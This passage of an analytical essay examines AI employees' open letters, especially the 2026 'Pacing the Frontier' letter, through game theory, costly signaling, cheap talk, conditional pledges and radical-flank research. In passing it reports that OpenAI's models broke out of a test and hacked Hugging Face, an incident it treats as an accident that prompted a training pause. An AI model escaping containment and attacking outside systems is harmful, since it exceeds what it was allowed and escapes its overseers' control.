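Let *p* be the probability, in the eyes of Google's leaders, that OpenAI will refuse. Refusing is then worth 3*p* to them on average, and accepting is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). They should refuse if

$$3p > 2p + (1-p)$$

which is true whenever *p* is more than a half. If OpenAI's leaders reason the same way, both companies may accept terms that neither wants, simply because each doubts the other. A letter that makes each more confident in the other could change both decisions.

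But suppose Google would most like to be the Pentagon's only supplier, so that accepting alone is worth 4 instead of 2. Accepting is then worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, which is always one point more than refusing, however sure Google is that OpenAI will refuse. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Finding out where the other company stands doesn't help, because each would accept even if it fully trusted the other to refuse.

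The employees' argument therefore depends on what their leaders want, which the letter couldn't show because it represented only some of the staff. The signers were also a small minority. Axios noted that Google's parent company had almost 200,000 employees and OpenAI somewhat under 10,000, though most of Google's don't work on AI. Unlike the OpenAI staff in 2023, the signers couldn't have shut down either company by leaving.

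OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the next day. Altman said it ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If he was right, the signers got much of what they wanted from OpenAI even though the companies hadn't acted together. Outsiders couldn't easily check his account, since they could read only parts of the contract and couldn't observe how the military used the models.

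Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported in late April that hundreds of Google's AI researchers had signed another letter, which asked the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work. They asked him to give up more than the February signers had, but their demand was probably easier to check. This is because a company either takes on classified work or doesn't, while its own engineers may never learn how a model is used on a secret network.

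### A request to the US government

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees turned to the government instead of their employers. The letter came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Metz and Ghaffary noted in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the letter had circulated among staff before that.

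Two nonprofits, Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards, helped to organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Encode AI, formerly Encode Justice, backed the Californian whistleblower bill. It is unclear whether the nonprofits or the employees chose the wording. An outside organiser was probably useful, because a company might hesitate to let a competitor's staff collect its employees' names.

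After the hopeful opening that Soares found too soft, the signers write that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. Nobody can easily predict how much that would speed up progress, and the signers see "a real risk" that AI systems will soon improve too fast for people to understand or control them.

The employees add that society "may need the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to set the pace for everyone. So they ask the US government to "support an international effort" to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

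This is a procedural demand. An outsider could check whether the government had announced its support, but the signers mention no budget or deadline and don't describe the tools, so a small research grant might count as support.

### Who signed

Of the 1,134 people who signed on the first day, 867 gave their names, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Anthropic had 533 signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Besides Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, the signers included a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer. One OpenAI employee is listed by his online name, "roon". He said he had given his real name but the organisers preferred "roon".

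By early August the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison. On the evening of the launch, Andrew Trask estimated the share of each company's staff that had signed, and thezvi reproduced his estimates.

| Company | Signers | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4% |

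These numbers are rough, because Trask took the employee totals from LinkedIn and counted signers by searching the letter's website for each company's name. The figure for Google clearly leaves out most of its workforce. Even so, Anthropic's share was about three times OpenAI's, which fits Anthropic's reputation for attracting people who worry about AI. Signing may also have been easier at a company whose chief executive had signed.

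Well over 90 per cent of the staff at these companies hadn't signed, though many may not have seen the letter before it came out. The organisers seem to have focused on senior people, and the share among well-known researchers was much higher than 4 per cent. Almost a quarter of the launch signers withheld their names, presumably because signing can hurt them personally. They add to the total, but colleagues who are nervous about signing can't tell who they are.

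Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Anthropic pointed out that it had already called for such tools in research published in June. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to US government-led work, alongside other companies and open-source AI developers. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI "safely and securely". Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Meta declined to comment. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that the rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

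OpenAI's board couldn't have endorsed the 2023 staff letter without resigning, but both companies could support this one and carry on as before.

### Why ask the government?

The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky didn't see why Amodei and other company leaders needed help. "They could just stop," he wrote.

He was right in one sense, since a company can stop alone, at least for a while. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Altman as saying that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. But a short pause after an accident sets a company back much less than a long one during which competitors keep working.

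The headline's comparison with the prisoner's dilemma is apt. In *We Will Not Be Divided*, employees hoped that their companies would refuse the Pentagon once each knew what the others would do. That knowledge wouldn't be enough for a slowdown if each company would still gain by racing ahead while the rest slowed. The companies would also need a way to check on each other and a penalty for cheating. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) similarly explained that the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules.

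Competition law is another reason to involve the government. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that an agreement between AI companies to slow down could look like competitors conspiring to limit output, which the Sherman Act restricts. Existing exemptions give only partial protection, so the employees' managers couldn't simply agree to a slowdown.

The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. The signers would presumably answer that the effort has to be international, but they addressed only the US government and didn't say how it should persuade China.

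Employees also made requests of their own companies. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. He would like them to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted to begin with more openness about how companies train their most advanced models and use them internally. A company could do much of that without waiting for its competitors, and outsiders could check whether it had.

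### Prepare to pace, and nothing about extinction

The letter asks for preparation, which made it acceptable to people who doubt that slowing down is a good idea. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He could hardly have signed a demand to slow down immediately, but he signed this letter because he would still prefer a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive.

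The drafters also wrote "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause". Unlike a pause, a slower pace lets a company keep working. The word "pace" also leaves open whether development should slow down or speed up. Anthropic told Gold that the tools should include "the ability to slow" AI development, while OpenAI referred only to pacing it in its endorsement.

Journalists didn't always preserve the distinction. The headline and opening of Gold's article reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI development, while Nolan and The Decoder explained that the signers weren't asking anyone to slow down yet. The careful wording may have reassured people who were deciding whether to sign, but a reader who saw only Gold's headline would have thought the signers were asking for a slowdown now.

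The signers also don't mention extinction. They warn that people may lose control of AI, but don't say what might happen then. The organisers of the Red Lines call also left out extinction, to keep heads of state on board. The employees' omission led to a dispute over whether their wording was too ambiguous. But the website let signers add personal comments, and 70 had done so by the end of the first day. Gao could call for a slowdown there without committing the other signers to it.

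Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". This supports Mowshowitz's view that stronger wording would have deterred many of them, although the signers Wildeford talked to may not have been typical.

By September, some employees wanted more than the letter had asked for. Jacob Coxon, one of the July signers, left Anthropic that month and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) describes AI workers discussing his departure in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Six people told the paper that some staff were now urging top executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards. Others had formed the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. These employees may have held back in July to keep the letter acceptable, or changed their minds over the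 summer as more details of the Hugging Face attack came out.

### How the four letters compare

| Letter | Addressee | What an outsider could check | Signers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff letter, November 2023 | OpenAI's board | Whether the directors resigned and Altman returned | About 700 of some 770 employees | Altman returned within a week, and most of the directors left |
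| Right to Warn, June 2024 | AI companies | Contracts and published policies, but not quiet retaliation | 13 | Companies adopted some of the protections, one of them before the letter |
| We Will Not Be Divided, February 2026 | Leaders of Google and OpenAI | Whether the companies made a deal, but not how the military used their models | Over 200 on the first evening | OpenAI made a deal the next day; Google was still negotiating in April |
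| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | US government | Whether it announced support, but not whether the support was adequate | 1,134 on the first day, 1,324 by early August | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and in September Amodei called for the industry to slow down |

The OpenAI staff made the most specific demand and got the fastest result, but specificity may not have been the reason. They also made a credible threat to leave, and only a few directors stood in their way. *Pacing the Frontier* made no threat and asked for something that no single company could provide. Even if it had named a budget and a deadline, it might have got no further with the US government.

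The numbers of signers are also hard to interpret. About 90 per cent of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter, which contained a drastic demand, and about 3 per cent signed the mild request of 2026. This difference is not good evidence that drastic demands are more popular, because OpenAI had become almost 14 times as large by 2026, and in 2023 its employees believed that their jobs and shares were at stake that week.

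The two Google letters of 2026 make a fairer comparison, since they came from the same company and concerned the same customer. More than 160 people at Google signed the February letter on its first evening, and hundreds signed the stricter one in April. The stricter demand doesn't seem to have deterred many people, but two more months of news about the Pentagon could have attracted enough new signers to replace any it did. Other petitions may have drawn too few signatures for anyone outside the companies to hear of them. If those were the badly worded ones, looking only at the published letters would make wording seem less important than it is.

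An organiser could test the effect of the wording by randomly showing half of a company's staff a letter with the word "pace" and the other half the same letter with "pause", then counting how many in each half were willing to sign. The test would have to happen before publication, because afterwards everyone would know which version their colleagues had signed.

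## What does a signature show about the person who signs?

An employee who signs a letter about pacing AI may still object when her own project is delayed, and so may her managers. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed the 2023 sentence on extinction, and their companies went on competing to build more powerful models. They may not have meant it, or they may have meant it but seen no point in stopping alone. A signature reveals less about a person's convictions if people without those convictions would also have signed.

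### Acts that are hard to fake

Employers have a similar problem, because any applicant can claim to be good at the job. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed how education can help employers tell applicants apart, even if it doesn't make them better at the work.

In his example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Education costs the less productive applicants twice as much, in effort as well as money. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education, and 1 to everybody else. The education costs a less productive applicant 1.5, which would leave her with 0.5, so she takes the lower wage instead. It costs a more productive applicant only 0.75, which leaves her with 1.25, so she gets the education, and the employer finds that his rule works. If he asked for 0.8 units, everyone would get them, and if he asked for 2.5, nobody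 would, so in either case he couldn't tell the two groups apart.

A costly signal is informative because people without the belief or intention in question would find it too burdensome to send. A burdensome act can therefore still reveal nothing if people without that belief or intention would do it too.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make their threats more believable to other countries. A leader can sink costs, for instance by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. She can also tie her hands by making a threat in public, so that voters will punish her if she backs down. An AI company sinks costs when it delays a profitable model, and ties its hands when it makes a public promise that would be embarrassing to break.

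In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands. He admitted that real leaders don't always fit this pattern. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* added two more kinds, costs that people pay in instalments and costs that they can later reduce. In his experiments, all four kinds made a signal more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs could do so when the costs were low.

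### How much should a signature change a reader's mind?

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 heads of AI companies, 300 would accept a binding slowdown. A reader who knows nothing else about a member of this group should put the chance that he would accept one at 30 per cent.

Now someone circulates a vague text about the dangers of AI, and 90 per cent of the willing heads sign it, along with 70 per cent of the unwilling. The chance that a signer is willing is

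$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.7} \approx 0.36$$

Suppose instead that the heads can do something costly, such as delaying a finished model for six months, and that 50 per cent of the willing do it but only 5 per cent of the unwilling. The chance that a head who does it is willing is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.5}{0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.05} \approx 0.81$$

| What the head does | Willing heads who do this | Unwilling heads who do this | Chance that such a head is willing |
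|---|---|---|---|
| Signs the vague text | 270 | 490 | 36% |
| Doesn't sign it | 30 | 210 | 12.5% |
| Takes the costly step | 150 | 35 | 81% |
| Doesn't take it | 150 | 665 | 18% |

The percentages are invented, but what a signature shows depends mostly on the ratio between them. Willing heads are only about 1.3 times as likely as unwilling ones to sign the vague text, but ten times as likely to take the step that requires a sacrifice.

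Refusing to sign a vague statement is more informative than signing it, because almost every head of an AI company is willing to sign. If Meta's leaders had the chance to sign the 2023 statement and declined, the public may have learned more about them from their absence than it learned about Altman from his signature.

### What interested parties can say for free

A signature on a vague text is close to cheap talk, a message that requires no sacrifice from the sender and isn't binding. People can still learn from cheap talk. For example, members of a bomb disposal squad can believe each other because they all want the same thing (Dean, 2017, *Cheap Talk*).

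*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's can still inform the listener, but only roughly. The further their interests diverge, the less precise the information becomes.

In the standard case, the speaker knows a number between 0 and 1, such as how safe a company's new model is, and every value is equally likely. An official wants to give the company exactly as much freedom as the model's safety justifies, while the head of the company always wants 0.05 more. If the official believed precise figures, the company head would report 0.65 when the truth was 0.60. The official would learn to subtract the difference, the company head would add more, and the figures would soon be uninformative.

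But she can credibly tell him which of a few ranges the number is in. If her bias is *b*, each range has to be 4*b* longer than the one below it, or she would sometimes gain by naming the wrong one. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give the resulting condition. A scale from 0 to 1 has room for *N* ranges only if

$$2bN(N-1) < 1$$

With a bias of 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so at most three distinct messages are credible.

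| What the head says | True safety of the model | Freedom the official grants |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "Middling" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "High" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

If the model's safety is at the upper cut-off of 0.47, she would like about 0.52, which is halfway between 0.30 and 0.73, so she is equally happy to say "middling" or "high". If the model is safer than that, she prefers to say "high", and if it is less safe, she prefers "middling", so she has no reason to lie.

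In *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025), a speaker whose bias reaches 1/12 has only two credible messages, and one whose bias reaches 1/4 can say nothing credible. An audience can increase the speaker's effective bias, as it does in one three-person example where she cares how a witness reacts. The head of an AI company who signs an open letter has many witnesses, including investors, employees and competitors.

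The ranges get wider toward the end of the scale that the speaker prefers. "High" covers more than half the scale and "low" covers about an eighth, so the official learns much more from an admission of "low" than from a reassurance of "high". By this reasoning, a company head who says AI could cause extinction deserves more attention than one who says it is perfectly safe.

That conclusion holds only if the head wants looser rules. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that alarming letters advertise how powerful the companies' products are. A large company might also welcome licences that keep small competitors out. A reader who doesn't know whether signing serves the signer's interests can't tell whether the signer is admitting a danger or promoting the company.

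The model differs from open letters in other ways too. It assumes that the speaker knows the truth, but no company head knows how likely extinction is. The speaker also chooses her own message, while signers can only accept or refuse the drafter's words. Finally, the model assumes that lying carries no penalty in itself, which isn't always true. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, the economist Navin Kartik treats cheap talk as one extreme and claims that anyone can verify as the other. The signature of a scientist who would feel ashamed to sign something she doesn't believe falls somewhere in between.

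Hasani Balyani and colleagues note that people in laboratory experiments often reveal more than the theory predicts. When they had eight AI language models play the speaker, most messages were the true number plus the bias. A listener who knew the bias could subtract it, so the exaggeration gained the models nothing.

### What the company heads did next

None of the three heads stopped competing after he signed in 2023. This is weaker evidence that they oppose a slowdown for everyone than it seems, because a head who would welcome one may still refuse to slow down alone. In the example, if 95 per cent of the willing heads and all of the unwilling ones keep competing, learning that a signer has kept competing lowers the chance that he is willing only from 36 to 34 per cent.

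Lab heads' reactions to rules that would also bind their competitors are more revealing. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans from developers of the largest models, and said that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic wrote that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill. OpenAI's position doesn't prove that Altman would reject every binding rule, since he could dislike this one and support another. But a lab head who is unwilling to accept binding rules is more likely to oppose such a bill than one who is willing.

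Anthropic had also done more than sign. In September 2023 it published a policy promising to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous ability. This promise tied the company's hands, in Fearon's sense. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it made releasing a model without those protections more damaging to Anthropic's reputation.

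It had not restricted them very strictly. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second let Anthropic lower its protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent measures.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that he saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*).

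According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member contrasted the new approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The old approach was less binding than that phrase implies. Odysseus ordered his crew to keep him tied up however much he begged, whereas Anthropic could release itself by publishing a new version of its policy.

Removing the promise is stronger evidence of whether Anthropic would pause alone than of whether it would accept a slowdown that bound everyone. Its new policy still contains commitments that apply when the company can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. That month, Anthropic was also refusing the Pentagon's terms for military use despite threats from the Defense Department, so it was prepared to take risks for some of its principles.

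But the change does make the company's next promise less informative. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in its commitments. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought it better for the company to be honest than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't honor. They also pointed out that a company that stops work because of danger sends the public a credible signal that the danger is serious. Publishing a report about unacceptable risk while releasing the model anyway will not get the same reaction.

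### The shares Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI then required departing staff to promise silence. He refused, and so risked losing his shares, which press reports valued at about 1.7 million dollars, most of what his family owned.

This comes close to meeting Spence's condition. A person with nothing critical to say gives up nothing by promising to keep quiet, so she signs and keeps the money, while someone who badly wants to warn the public would give up a great deal by signing. He may have had other motives for refusing, such as anger at the company or a guess that it would back down. OpenAI did back down, and he kept the shares, but he decided before he could know that it would.

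His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere, but much weaker evidence that he was right about AI, since people have given up fortunes for mistaken beliefs. It also doesn't prove that colleagues who accepted the terms weren't worried. In the example, half of the willing heads don't take the costly step. Similarly, an employee with three children and a mortgage might need the money no matter how frightened she is.

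Two months later, Kokotajlo signed the Right to Warn letter under his own name. Readers who knew about the shares had good reason to give his name more weight than a signature alone would deserve.

### Signing used to be riskier

The comparison with cheap talk is unfair to some of the people who signed in 2023. A young researcher with the career fears that Krueger described took a risk by signing, which makes the signature more credible as a sign of concern.

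The risk to a signer's reputation falls as more people sign, so a signature can become weaker evidence that the signer is worried. Suppose that 30 per cent of all researchers are worried and that, while the subject is taboo, 20 per cent of the worried researchers would sign and 1 per cent of the others. About 90 per cent of the signers would then be worried. Once hundreds of famous people have signed and the subject is respectable, perhaps 80 per cent of the worried researchers would sign and 40 per cent of the others, so only about 46 per cent of the signers would be worried.

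*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists such changes of meaning over time as one difficulty with AI companies' signals of good intent. For the organisers of the 2023 statement, the change was partly a sign of success, because they had wanted to make it easier to speak. They did this by publishing several hundred names at once.

Signing was also riskier for some people than for others. Altman had been talking publicly about the dangers of AI and asking for licences before the statement came out, so signing it added little risk to his reputation. The argument about the taboo therefore applies much more to the junior researchers on the list than to the company heads.

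Employees can avoid most of the sacrifice by signing anonymously, as almost a quarter of the launch signers of *Pacing the Frontier* did. An anonymous signature is therefore poor evidence that the signer would make a sacrifice, and nobody can later compare the signer's conduct with it. But anonymous signers also get no credit, so an employee who only wants to impress her colleagues, or to impress a chief executive who has already signed, has no reason to sign anonymously. Anonymous signatures may therefore be fairly good evidence of what people believe, provided that the organisers check where the signers work.

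A named signature is harder to interpret because how much the signer risks depends on their employer. At Anthropic, whose chief executive also signed, signing may even have helped an employee's career.

### Promises that depend on other people

Many of these signers have the same excuse for carrying on, that stopping alone would achieve little. A conditional pledge removes that excuse because it binds a person only if enough others join.

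Dean describes villagers who can catch their prey only if they all hunt. Each knows how tiresome the hunt would be for her, but not how tiresome it would be for the others. If they can't talk beforehand, nobody goes. So each first announces "yes" or "no", and they hunt only if everyone says yes. Saying yes takes no effort, but the villagers can believe it, because someone who would rather stay at home gains nothing by saying it.

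Unanimity is hard to reach, though. If each of seven villagers has a ten in eleven chance of finding the hunt worthwhile, all seven say yes only about half the time.

In May 2026 a post on the forum LessWrong, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, proposed something similar for researchers. Each would promise to stop work on making AI more capable for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of every frontier AI company signed. The provisional list of companies was OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Researchers could keep the promise by taking unpaid leave or by working only on safety. The proposal's model was a group of biologists who had agreed to stop their own work on mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

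The organisers would verify each person's employer but keep the names secret until the condition was met. A website would show how many people had pledged at each company, without naming the companies. Researchers could see how close they were to a walkout without revealing to their managers that they had pledged.

The condition applies to every company, so the pledges take effect only when the company with the fewest reaches *N*. If *N* were 50, and six companies had 500 pledges each but the seventh had 49, nobody would have to stop.

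The author argued that the pledge would be a stronger statement than earlier open letters even if the walkout never happened, because signers would have shown that they were willing to make a sacrifice. Whether they would have shown this depends on how likely they thought the walkout was. If a walkout would cost a researcher 300,000 dollars and she thinks there is one chance in 100 that it will happen, her expected loss is 3,000 dollars. If she is sure that DeepSeek's staff will never join, she is risking nothing, so her pledge doesn't show that she would accept a loss. Pledges become more informative as the totals approach the threshold, especially if signers may withdraw and don't.

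Researchers would also be tempted to break their promise, because a researcher who pledges and then keeps working still gets her salary, whereas a villager who says yes and stays at home gets no meat. Publishing the names once the condition is met would help, because colleagues could see who had broken the promise.

The author had no real solution to some of the practical problems. Checking a work email address might alert the employer. Researchers who walked out could lose their jobs, and many of those in the United States on H-1B visas would have 60 days to find another sponsor. Chinese researchers might face worse. A commenter estimated that less careful companies were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would also need people from xAI. The OpenAI staff who threatened to leave in 2023 had an easier decision, because Microsoft had promised them jobs.

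Campaigners have tried the idea with a smaller sacrifice. Supporters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues against building superintelligence, have asked people to promise to attend a march if 100,000 others do. In the discussion *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March*, one person who had pledged despite disagreeing with the book thought more people would join if the organisers didn't tie the march to it. A supporter in the same discussion thought he might have been both the first and the second person to sign up because he had entered his details twice, which shows why the names need checking.

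A conditional pledge would suit company heads even better than a march, because they would state directly whether they would accept a slowdown that bound everyone, whereas the worked example had to rely on inference. A willing head could sign without fear of stopping alone, but an unwilling head who signed would risk being bound unless somebody else refused.

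## Does demanding more make smaller measures easier to accept?

The head of an AI company who won't promise to stop training new models might still let outside auditors test them. Some campaigners think he is more likely to accept the auditors if somebody has already asked him to stop. They often call this shifting the Overton window, though Joseph Overton's original idea was slightly different.

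### What the Overton window describes

The Overton window is the range of policies that politicians can support without seriously risking their re-election, according to the Mackinac Center's *A Brief Explanation of The Overton Window*. Joseph Overton, an executive at the Michigan think tank, developed the idea in the mid-1990s. By the center's account, he was answering possible donors who asked why they should fund an organisation that couldn't pass laws. He told them that politicians can pass only what the public is ready for, so somebody has to persuade the public first.

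The Center's usual example is education, where possible policies run from no government involvement at all to compulsory federal schools for every child, and politicians choose from a range somewhere in the middle. The window can move a long way over time. The United States once banned alcohol, but virtually no American politician would propose that today.

Politicians rarely move the Overton window themselves. Those who support policies outside it are either unusually gifted leaders or, as the Mackinac Center puts it, people who "invite very tough re-election campaigns". The Center advises everyone else to build public support slowly and wait for politicians to follow. It doesn't advise anyone to demand something extreme so that something milder looks reasonable. Its staff complain in *Lehman Talks Overton* that people often misuse the term "Overton window".

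The window describes what politicians can support. It is not a proven law of persuasion, and the Center itself admits that it "doesn't describe everything about how politics works". It is also hard to test, because the easiest way to tell whether a policy is inside the window is to check whether politicians support it, and the window then can't explain why they do.

### Contrast, familiarity and radical neighbours

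People who say that a bold demand shifts the window may have any of several mechanisms in mind.

One reason demanding more might make smaller measures easier to accept is that people are more likely to grant a small request just after refusing a large one. Psychologists call making the large request first the door-in-the-face technique. In 1975 the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues asked students to work as unpaid counsellors to young offenders for two hours a week, for at least two years. When the students refused, the researchers asked them to take some young offenders to the zoo for two hours, and half agreed. Among students who heard only the zoo request, 17 per cent agreed.

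Each group had only 24 students, but the finding has held up fairly well. Genschow and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 400 people for *Does Social Psychology Persist Over Half a Century?* (2021) and found the effect again. Feeley, Anker and Aloe reviewed 35 years of such experiments in *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012) and found that the technique made people more likely to say yes, but not reliably more likely to do what they had agreed to.

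Contrast with a larger request doesn't seem to be enough to make people accept a smaller one. When Cialdini's team described both tasks and asked students to do either one, only a quarter agreed to the zoo trip. In another experiment, a different person made the small request after the student had refused the large one, and only about one in ten agreed. Cialdini concluded that people feel they should return a concession. If so, the technique wouldn't work when Yudkowsky demands a worldwide shutdown and another organisation then asks for audits, because the second organisation hasn't conceded anything. It might work for a campaign that demanded a ban and then publicly settled for audits, though many of its supporters would feel betrayed.

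Familiarity is a separate mechanism. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words and unfamiliar characters, and found that they preferred the ones they had seen more often. A ban on superintelligence may likewise sound less strange with repetition. That would make the ban itself more acceptable, whether or not it helped any smaller measure. Unlike the people in Zajonc's experiments, however, people who keep hearing about a ban also keep hearing objections to it.

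The radical flank effect concerns groups rather than requests. It describes how a movement's more extreme groups affect support for its moderate ones. After seeing a radical group, the public may find a moderate one more reasonable, or may decide that the whole movement is unreasonable.

### Who gave money to the civil rights movement?

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term in the 1980s while studying the American civil rights movement. Many people believed that radical black activists had turned white Americans against the movement. Haines tested this by looking at how much outside donors gave to seven organisations between 1952 and 1970. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990) lists the organisations from the most moderate, the National Urban League, to the most radical, the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee.

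The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957 on, while the two most radical groups generally lost income after 1965. According to Waging Nonviolence's *Radical tactics are likely to help the climate movement, not hurt it* (2022), the whole movement's income grew about five- to sevenfold during the most radical period of the early 1960s, and the moderates received most of the new money. The article's writer runs a research organisation that studies protest, and favours the theory. Haines also counted the civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965 as a benefit of radicalism, because the government had chosen the moderates' demands over the radicals'.

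Morgan points out that 46 per cent of Haines's income figures were estimates or missing. The gaps were smaller for the moderate groups, which matter most for the argument. Haines also had no income figures for the Black Panthers or the Black Muslims, although he thought their growing appeal had helped the moderates.

The main problem, which better accounts wouldn't solve, is that radicals may not have caused the rise in donations to moderates. Donors may have given more in the 1960s because they had seen television footage of black students being attacked at lunch counters, and chosen the organisations they already knew. The cause may even run the other way, since activists can turn radical because a moderate rival is getting all the attention.

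### Radical tactics and radical demands

Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning what people read. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments that did this, with 1,116 and 1,656 participants. Each participant read about one activist group, then about a moderate group that was described the same way to everyone. The researchers varied the first group's tactics and agenda separately.

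In the larger experiment, on climate change, the first group either held marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. It wanted either to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within a year. The table gives average support for the moderate group on a 100-point scale.

| What the first group wanted | It held marches and teach-ins | It damaged property and threw things |
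|---|---|---|
| A phase-out over 15 years | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| An end to all fossil fuels within a year | 70.2 | 72.8 |

Overall, radical tactics raised support for the moderates from 69.3 to 73.2. The radical agenda made no clear difference.

Open letters are a peaceful tactic, like marches and teach-ins, whether they ask for a six-month pause or an indefinite ban. Among the peaceful groups, support for the moderates was 1.8 points higher when the agenda was radical. With about 400 people reading each version, answers varied enough that a gap of that size could easily be chance.

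The experiment doesn't prove that radical demands have no effect. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the agenda's effect, calculated from the published averages and the spread of the answers, runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 3, so the true effect could be nearly as large as the 4 points that Simpson and colleagues measured for tactics. In their other experiment, on animal rights, a radical agenda made participants identify slightly more with the moderate group but didn't increase their support for it.

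A radical agenda did reduce support for the group that held it. On a seven-point scale, support for the first animal rights group was 4.5 when it wanted better conditions on farms and less meat-eating, and 2.5 when it wanted people to stop using animal products altogether. Radical tactics, which included dousing streets and meat lorries with blood and entrails, reduced support about half as much, from 3.9 to 3.0. A drafter who asks for more than she wants, in the hope of helping moderates, would therefore lose a lot of support, and these experiments didn't detect any benefit to the moderates.

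Simpson and colleagues suspect that tactics had more effect than demands because the public trusts what activists have done more than what they say they want. If that is true of AI, moderates may benefit less from FLI's call for a prohibition than from the actions of Stop AI, a small group whose members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. But participants in the study read about the radical and moderate groups in succession, which makes a contrast more likely. The researchers also warn that the effect could weaken or reverse if opponents convince the public that a movement's radicals and moderates are the same people.

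The experiments are also only indirect evidence about smaller measures. Participants became more willing to support a moderate group, but radical tactics didn't change their views on climate policy.

### Two weeks in November

In daily life, people seldom read about a radical group and a moderate one within a few minutes. Social Change Lab, the research organisation behind the Waging Nonviolence article, studied a real campaign by Just Stop Oil. In November 2022, the group's activists stopped traffic on the motorway around London by climbing onto gantries above it. YouGov polled the same 1,415 people shortly before and after the week of protests (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024, *Nature Sustainability*).

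Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more conventional environmental organisation, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

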